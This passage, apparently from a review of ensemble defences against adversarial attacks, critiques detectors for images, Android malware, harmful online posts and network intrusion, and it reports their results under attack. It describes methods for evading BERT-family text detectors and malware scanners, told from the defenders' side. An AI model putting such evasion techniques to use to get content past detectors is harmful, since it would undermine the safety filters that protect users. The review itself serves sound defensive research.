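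Some of their figures are hard to reconcile. They report an AUROC of 0.971 for the single set of weights on all attacks pooled. But a pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs for the separate attacks, so it cannot exceed the highest of those, which was 0.967. They also set the alarm threshold to flag 10% of clean traffic, yet it flagged only 2.4% of FGSM attacks and 1.8% of L-infinity PGD attacks. At those rates, the AUROC for FGSM could be at most about 0.90, but they report 0.943.

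Olukola and Rahimi tested two attacks by attackers who knew the whole system and tried to cause a mistake while lowering its suspicion score. The better attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and left the system 94.4% accurate. But the six classifiers without the second stage were 95.8% accurate against the same attack, so the second stage doesn't explain the high accuracy. Neither attack lowered the suspicion score. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that causing a mistake conflicts with lowering the score. That is possible, but the attacks searched in random directions or with approximate gradients and may have been too weak.

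### Combining detectors that read the same network

The second stage can also combine detectors that don't predict classes. ENAD (ENsemble Adversarial Detector), which Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2023), in *Unity is strength*, introduced, uses three detectors that all read the hidden layers of one image network:

- LID, the nearest-neighbour detector that Aldahdooh and colleagues compared with SFAD.
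- A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average features of a class, adjusted for how the features normally vary together.
- A one-class support vector machine, which learns the region that clean pictures occupy.

Each detector gives one score per layer, and a logistic regression turns all the scores into a probability that the picture is adversarial. The labelled data contain equal numbers of clean, noisy and attacked pictures. The noisy pictures are labelled as clean, which should stop the system from treating every disturbance as an attack.

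Craighero and colleagues tested two network designs on three datasets with four attacks (FGSM, an iterated FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner). ENAD did better than all competing methods in most of these settings. They also found that the three detectors' predictions overlapped very little. This is useful evidence for the diversity argument, because the detectors use the same features of the same network and differ only in how they analyse them. The base classifiers in DNR and SFAD instead all perform the same kind of analysis on different layers.

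The attacks targeted the image network and did not account for ENAD's scores. Each detector's effectiveness also depended on the attack and the layer, so weights that suit one attack may not suit another. In that earlier comparison, for example, LID caught nearly all the direct PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 but almost none of the transferred ones. A second stage trained on direct attacks could therefore give LID too much weight for transferred attacks.

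In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023) looked for disagreement between a convolutional network and much simpler models. They trained logistic regressions, support vector machines and similar models to imitate the network's predictions. These surrogates received the raw image, features extracted from it or the network's own activations. The system checks whether the network and its surrogates choose different classes, how far apart their predictions are, and whether confidence drops. It uses several surrogates to make up for the weaknesses of each.

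The approach assumes that perturbations designed for a deep network will affect a shallow model differently. Feldsar and colleagues concede that shallow models are less effective at the task. A surrogate that approximates the network poorly will give different outputs on many clean images, but one that approximates it very well may also make the same mistakes.

In tests with seven white-box attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the method performed comparably to feature squeezing and three other detectors, and did not fail completely against any attack. Feldsar and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker with grey-box access, who lacks some information about the system, such as its weights. This is a harder test than an attacker who is unaware of the detector, but the missing information may protect this design less than most, because anyone who can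 query the network can train a logistic regression on its answers and include that copy in the attack.

### Hardening a malware ensemble

The systems described so far leave their base models as vulnerable as before. Li and Li instead applied adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) to a whole stack for detecting Android malware. Its second stage is linear: a weighted sum of the logits from several neural networks. They trained the networks to withstand attacks on the combined output, and learned the weights with the same objective while keeping the networks fixed. In a second version, each network also trained on a different attack, except for one that saw only unmodified apps.

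The experiments used two collections of apps. Drebin had 5,615 malicious apps and about 42,000 harmless ones, and Androzoo had 15,467 malicious and 91,295 harmless. Each app became a list of 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. The attacker could add or hide features only in ways that should leave the malware working.

During training, the attacker ran four versions of PGD and kept the most damaging result. Li and Li then tested with 26 attacks, some of which repeated that procedure for up to five rounds. The strongest also included GDKDE, which makes malware resemble harmless apps. The table gives the percentage of 800 malicious apps that each system still detected.

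| Apps and attack | One ordinary network | One hardened network | Hardened ensemble | Hardened ensemble, varied attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, unmodified | 96.63 | 98.38 | 98.38 | 98.25 |
| Drebin, best of four PGDs | 0.00 | 71.13 | 71.00 | 79.63 |
| Drebin, repeated | 0.00 | 65.13 | 38.25 | 52.75 |
| Drebin, repeated with GDKDE | 0.00 | 63.13 | 36.13 | 51.00 |
| Androzoo, unmodified | 97.75 | 98.75 | 98.25 | 98.13 |
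| Androzoo, best of four PGDs | 22.63 | 42.25 | 83.88 | 82.75 |
| Androzoo, repeated | 22.63 | 29.75 | 59.63 | 72.75 |
| Androzoo, repeated with GDKDE | 0.63 | 19.13 | 36.50 | 30.13 |

These attackers knew the defence, including the second stage, and followed the gradients of the combined output. That makes the results more informative than most in this area.

Adversarial training helped a great deal, but combining several adversarially trained networks had no consistent effect. Against the strongest attack, the single adversarially trained network caught 12 to 27 percentage points more malware than the ensembles on Drebin and 11 to 17 points less on Androzoo. The main comparison doesn't include an ensemble trained without attacks, so it can't separate the benefit of joint training from the benefit of using several networks.

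The defence also depends closely on the attack it trained on. Repeating the same four methods for a few more rounds reduced the first ensemble's detection rate on Drebin from 71.00% to 38.25%. The new method, GDKDE, lowered it by only another two points, but did much more damage on Androzoo. Hardening also raised the false positive rate on Drebin from 0.32% for the ordinary network to 3.66% for the single hardened one and 4.96% for the first ensemble.

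Real attackers might do less well than these figures suggest. Li and Li tested a sample of the modified apps on an emulator. Of the eight whose original versions ran, three still ran after modification, two installed but failed to run, and three could not be installed.

They also sent 800 modified apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs over 70 antivirus scanners. In this case the attacker had no access to the scanners and prepared the apps against the varied ensemble. Most of the apps triggered fewer than 25 scanners, but every app triggered at least one. A majority vote would therefore have missed most of this malware. A rule that needs only one alarm would have caught all of it, but would also have raised every scanner's false alarms.

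### Alternating between detectors and weights

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, trained the second stage more elaborately. Their base detectors are five language models: BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT. Another language model, LLaMA, first rewrites each post several times while keeping its meaning. Every base detector then gives every version a probability of being harmful, and a small neural network sets the weight of each probability.

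The weighting network starts from a rule based on disagreement. Before any learning, the typical weight of one detector's score for one version is proportional to

exp( exp(−α · variance of that version's scores across detectors) + exp(−β · variance of that detector's scores across versions) )

where α and β are positive constants. In a made-up example with three detectors, the original post scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, and a rewritten version scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.85. The variances across detectors are 0.127 and 0.002. With α = 10, and considering only the first term, the rewritten version's scores get about twice the weight of the original's. The final score is then 0.70, compared with 0.63 for a plain average and 0.40 for the original post alone. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would call the post harmful, although the average for the original would have let it through.

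SFAD and AMDS use disagreement among detectors as a sign of attack, whereas this rule uses it to give a version of the post less weight. The rule suits attacks that fool only some of the detectors. If an attack fools all of them on the original post, the variance is low and the misleading scores get full weight, so the defence relies on the rewriting to undo the attack.

Training alternates between the base detectors and the weighting network. The detectors learn from one set of clean and attacked posts, then the weighting network learns from a separate set, and each stays fixed while the other trains. The separate sets serve the same purpose as held-out predictions in ordinary stacking.

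Chai and colleagues tested the system on hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. The results below are for PHEME, a collection of 6,425 tweets about news events, some of them rumours. Three of the attacks appeared in training: one misspells words, one replaces them with synonyms and one rephrases parts of the text. A fourth, which finds the most influential words and changes them in several ways, appeared only in the test. The table gives accuracy under attack and, in brackets, the share of attacks that succeeded.

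| Version | Known attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| One base detector (RoBERTa) | 78.94% (14.78%) | 69.23% (26.17%) |
| Five detectors, no adversarial training | 81.70% (13.64%) | 79.29% (16.80%) |
| Adversarial training of the base detectors only | 84.23% (11.25%) | 82.47% (13.89%) |
| Fixed weights for each detector | 84.55% (11.83%) | 81.69% (14.80%) |
| Full system | 85.59% (10.59%) | 82.91% (13.16%) |

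Most of the benefit of adversarial training came from hardening the base detectors. On known attacks, this raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, and hardening the weighting network as well added another 1.4. On the new attack, the gains were 3.2 and 0.4 points, and the 0.4-point gain was not statistically significant. So a second stage trained on attacks uses disagreement slightly better, but much of that advantage seems to be specific to the attacks it trained on.

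Using several detectors and several versions of each post mattered far more. In another test on PHEME, the most effective of the four attacks fooled plain BERT 74.95% of the time. Averaging BERT's scores over the rewritten versions cut this to 31.91%, and also averaging over all five detectors cut it to 19.68%, without any learned weights.

Chai and colleagues assume that attackers know the details of the detector. But when they compared versions, every system apparently faced the same attacked tweets, so the attacks can't have been designed for each system's own weighting network. The attacks also don't include a search for wording that would survive the rewriting and fool all five detectors together. The results are good evidence about varied attacks on text, but weaker evidence about an attacker who targets this stack.

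### An autoencoder behind the stack

Another option is to put a different kind of detector behind the second stage to catch attacks it misses. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* does this with a seven-classifier stack whose second stage is a logistic regression. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct harmless traffic, rechecks whatever the stack labels harmless. If a record's reconstruction error is higher than that of 95% of validation records, the system labels the record malicious.

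The attacked training records came from FGSM and from a generative network that learned to make malicious traffic look harmless. FGSM used the gradients of a separate neural network, and the generative network trained against its own discriminator and three simple classifiers. Neither attack targeted the stack or the autoencoder, or used any knowledge of them.

The next table shows the detection rates with and without each component.

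| Version | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | 72.42% | 86.05% |
| Stack and autoencoder | 77.80% | 86.23% |
| Stack with adversarial training | 90.29% | 99.78% |
| Stack with adversarial training and autoencoder | 92.99% | 99.97% |

The table probably doesn't measure resistance to attacks, although it seems to show that adversarial training is very effective and that the autoencoder adds little to an adversarially trained stack. The paper's conclusion gives the two final rates as results for unmodified traffic. The full system was also only 77.71% accurate overall on unmodified UNSW-NB15 traffic. If it caught 99.97% of malicious records, nearly all of its mistakes must have been harmless traffic that it flagged.

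Under attack, the full system did not always beat a single classifier. The following F1 scores combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malicious traffic caught). The nearest-neighbour classifier had trained only on unmodified traffic.

| Dataset and attack | Nearest neighbour alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, generative network | 76.30 | 77.24 |
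| NSL-KDD, FGSM | 83.58 | 89.22 |
| UNSW-NB15, generative network | 81.99 | 79.84 |
| UNSW-NB15, FGSM | 83.01 | 78.14 |

On UNSW-NB15, nearest neighbour, a simple classifier trained without attacks, scored higher than the stack trained on them, probably because the full system raised so many false alarms. The system scored lower even though its second stage had access to the predictions of nearest neighbour, which was one of the stack's seven base classifiers.
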